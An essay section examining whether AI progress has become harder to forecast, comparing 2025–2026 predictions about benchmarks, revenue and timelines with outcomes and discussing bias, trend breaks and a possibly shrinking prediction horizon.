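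## Whether the future has become harder to forecast

If the Singularity is a state that outsiders can't predict, and it is near, forecasts that reach towards it should be getting worse. The second definition is about the state itself, not the years before it, but as the event gets closer, more ordinary forecasts extend past it. If machines overtake people in 2028, for example, a forecast for 2030 has to cover what comes afterwards. People have now made and scored enough forecasts about AI to look for signs that they are getting worse.

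### Measuring predictability

One measure of how hard the future is to forecast is the error at a fixed distance ahead. Forecasters answer the same kind of question every year about the value twelve months later, and someone checks whether their errors grow over the years. For a quantity that grows by doubling, it makes sense to count the error in doublings, so a forecast of 10 when the truth is 40 is off by two doublings.

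Another measure is how wide forecasters' ranges need to be. If good forecasters have to widen their 80% ranges every year to stay calibrated, the future is getting harder to predict.

It also helps to compare forecasters with someone who just extends the past trend:

skill = 1 − (forecasters' typical error) / (trend's typical error)

Forecasting skill usually falls as forecasts look further ahead, and Vinge's prediction horizon can reasonably be defined as the point where skill reaches zero. Skill can be small even for good forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets, where people bet on events, forecast sports results and film revenues with errors only 3% to 6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, suspects that most of the remaining error is due to chance. The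 blog's author disagrees, partly because sports leagues deliberately keep their games hard to predict.

Researchers have measured how far ahead people can forecast ordinary world events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study of superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. They could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had caught up with the superforecasters. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest.

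Those results are hard to reconcile with a general collapse in forecasting ability, but they don't rule out a decline, because a contest only ranks its entrants against each other, and all of them could be getting worse. The AI systems' skill may also not extend to unusual questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse about a year ago on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

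### Bias and lost predictability

Large errors don't by themselves mean that the future has become unpredictable. Suppose four forecasts are too low by 1, 1.2, 0.8 and 1 doublings. Four others miss by 1.2 too low, 1.1 too high, 0.8 too low and 0.9 too high. Both sets have an average squared error of about 1.02. In general,

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

In the first set, nearly all of the error is bias, so doubling every forecast would almost eliminate it. In the second set, the average error is zero, so no such correction helps. Only the second kind of error means that predictability has been lost.

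Correcting forecasts for a past bias works only if the bias stays the same, and for most of AI's history forecasts erred in the other direction, predicting progress too early. Good, for example, thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000. In 1993 Vinge acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Anyone who responded to that record by moving every AI forecast later would have done badly in 2025.

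Vinge gave definite dates partly so that nobody could accuse him of always putting the event thirty years away. His main forecast, superhuman intelligence within thirty years, expired in March 2023. That month, OpenAI released GPT-4, which could handle programming tasks that take a person about four minutes. The main forecast was therefore wrong, but his wider range, 2005 to 2030, has four years left.

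Vinge based the forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop he cited, most participants thought hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. He wrote that if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Individual processors did stop getting much faster around 2004, but computing power as a whole kept growing. Although Vinge called the future unknowable, this forecast was very testable. However, it concerns when the Singularity arrives and reveals little about the world afterwards.

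### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent comparison of AI forecasts with what happened is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd, which covers 18 months of forecasts. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had himself made forecasts for LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the table, FrontierMath is a test of hard mathematics and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of hard programming.

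| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI finishes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
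| Share of work tasks done with AI help (most forecasters) | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel, but he did not expect scores on FrontierMath to reach 97% until 2030. The largest error is in the mathematics row, where the milestone was reached in less than two years when the researchers had expected it to take about thirty. Todd had given that milestone a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

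Every forecast in the table was too low, but the pattern is weaker than it looks. Todd published in October 2026, when a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but could not yet have proved too high. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue by December was still open, and he thought it might turn out too optimistic. Todd also says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and many of his forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new. When the faster pace continued, those forecasts were all too low for the same reason, so the six misses are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be.

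Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

The *AI 2027* scenario erred the other way. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the pace they had described, or 75% when averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. In July they raised their preferred figure to about 75% too. The scenario was too low on revenue, however, with the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It was also meant as a single most likely story, not a middle estimate, so errors on the fast side are less surprising than in an ordinary forecast.

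Naam's comparison of benchmarks with OpenAI's internal data also found that some predictions of progress were too fast. So people have underestimated how well AI would do on tests but, at least in this case, overestimated how much of that performance would carry over to messier work.

### When the correction falls short

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, knew about the bias and tried to allow for it. In January 2026 the best model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person five hours. The trend since 2019 implied that this task length would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra thought progress might have sped up and forecast 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this looked much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, and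 Cotra now guessed over 100 hours by December. If 100 is right, the January forecast was too low by about two doublings, and allowing for acceleration had removed only about a tenth of the trend's error.

It is unclear how anyone would check this. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the top of the matching 60% range is about three times the bottom. Cotra's range for the end of the year was slightly narrower, so she was in effect more certain about what AI would do in ten months than METR was about what an existing model could do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

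The problem remained in November, when METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Forecasters may therefore have to widen their ranges because the tests are running out, even if progress is just as regular as before. The rate of progress is easier to estimate than the level of capability. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but one plausible kind of error could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

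### When a trend breaks

A steady trend is easy to forecast, even when it is fast. A break in the trend is a better sign than speed that forecasting has become harder, and OpenAI published data in November that seem to show a large break. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the *log-perplexity* of OpenAI's models after pretraining. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. The company's major mathematical results began with a model that scored about 0.76, or 47%.

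In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 of these models. The score, where lower is better, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

Standard scaling laws don't predict this. They have roughly the form

L = L₀ + A/C^b

where L is the loss (here the log-perplexity), L₀ a floor that no model can get below, C the effective computing power used in training, and A and b constants. If C grows by the same factor every year, the gap between L and L₀ shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly improvement gets *smaller*. For the curve to become seven times steeper, the growth of C has to change abruptly. If C had been tripling every year, it would have to start growing more than 2,000-fold a year, which is hard to believe. But if it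 had been growing by only 30% a year, about sixfold would be enough.

The second case may be close to what happened. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, which let it apply two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. OpenAI similarly credits long-term research and investment in computing for most of the acceleration, and automation for a smaller part. If this is right, the acceleration comes from a backlog, and the pace should drop again once the backlog has cleared.

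Other evidence also makes the break look less dramatic. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the acceleration at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the lines. Two indices that combine many tests of AI ability show no break at that date. Anthropic's own curve, released on 4 December, shows that its models' loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less marked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. AI progressed rapidly over those nearly three years, but the progress came from later stages of training, so a forecast of AI's abilities based on pretraining loss would have missed all of it.

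The combined indices have also had breaks. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist writes that OpenAI's progress on one index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's progress was close to a straight line before and after its speedup. He suspects that both got the same one-off boost from training models to reason, at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* used a stricter method, testing which simple curves best predicted data they had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and also attributed it to reasoning models. A forecaster can recover from such breaks by fitting a new line, if the breaks are infrequent enough.

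Nobody can forecast the *content* of progress in the same way. Pachocki writes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Yudkowsky put it more strongly, writing that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Getting from 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months at the new pace, compared with roughly three years at the old one. OpenAI can forecast the loss better than it can forecast the abilities that will come with it, which is a practical example of Popper's limit. If progress speeds up, people will have less time between surprises.

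### How far experts disagree

Expert forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 placed an intelligence explosion in 2027. According to Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the model that replaced its forecasts that December had central dates of May 2031 for an AI system that automates coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. METR then published its report on faster progress at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as writing that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

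The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar change on 13 November. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI", the lowest grade of artificial general intelligence, before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate on Patel's podcast two days later, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

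Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the forecasts are about different events. Legg's minimal AGI could arrive in 2027 and Erdil's full automation in 2040 without either being wrong. Small differences of opinion about speed also lead to large differences in dates. Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away. If each doubling takes six months, it is five years away, and if each takes four months, a little over three. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it is just over two years away. A few months of data can hardly distinguish these cases, so two people who agree about everything AI can do today may still disagree by three years. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, makes the same point about extrapolating an exponential. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

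But Patel's and Kokotajlo's revisions are evidence of difficulty. A forecaster who uses all the available information shouldn't be able to guess which way the next revision will go, so a series of revisions in one direction suggests slow updating. Within twenty months, Kokotajlo's group moved its dates years later and its leader then moved back to the original year. That reversal seems more likely to reflect a subject that is hard to predict.

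### Slow updating or a shrinking horizon?

Slow updating explains most of the record. The misses in Todd's table were all in the same direction, and his forecasts improved once he identified his two main mistakes, betting against the faster trend and misreading how benchmark scores rise. The reaction to METR's report also fits this explanation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR estimated an overall speed-up of about two times. But Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, so people who were surprised in November had not used information they already had.

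A shrinking prediction horizon would look much the same at first, though. If most surprises are accelerations, most forecasts will be too low, whether the forecasters are slow to adjust or the accelerations are unforeseeable. Cotra's experience fits a shrinking horizon better than Todd's does, because she corrected for the bias and still missed.

In a simple model, trends break at random, on average λ times a year, and forecasts fail once a break has happened. The chance of getting through T years without a break is e^(−λT), which falls to one half after 0.69/λ years. That is about 17 months if breaks come every two years on average, and about four months if they come every six months. Forecasting therefore gets harder in this model if breaks become more frequent. The handful seen since 2024, in different measures and at different companies, is too few to tell whether that is happening.

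Two more years of data could help show whether forecasters have merely been slow to adjust or the forecasting horizon is shrinking. Forecasters would answer the same questions every quarter, looking three, six, twelve and twenty-four months ahead, and each new round would be corrected for the average error in earlier rounds. If forecasters have merely been slow, the corrected errors should shrink and fall on both sides of zero, and their ranges should contain the true value about as often as they said they would. If the horizon is shrinking, the corrected errors at twelve months should grow, and skill should fall to zero first at twenty-four months, then at twelve, then at six. New and harder tests would be essential, because without them nobody could tell whether a model's performance was unpredictable or the existing tests could no longer measure it.

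The questions should also include subjects that AI hasn't yet changed much, such as employment and elections. If only forecasts about AI research get worse, forecasting has failed only in one fast-moving field, as has happened before in other fields. Under the second definition, forecasts about everything else would have to fail too. Forecasters would also have to say in advance what they expect if companies or governments deliberately slow AI development, because a pause would make many forecasts wrong without making the technology less predictable.
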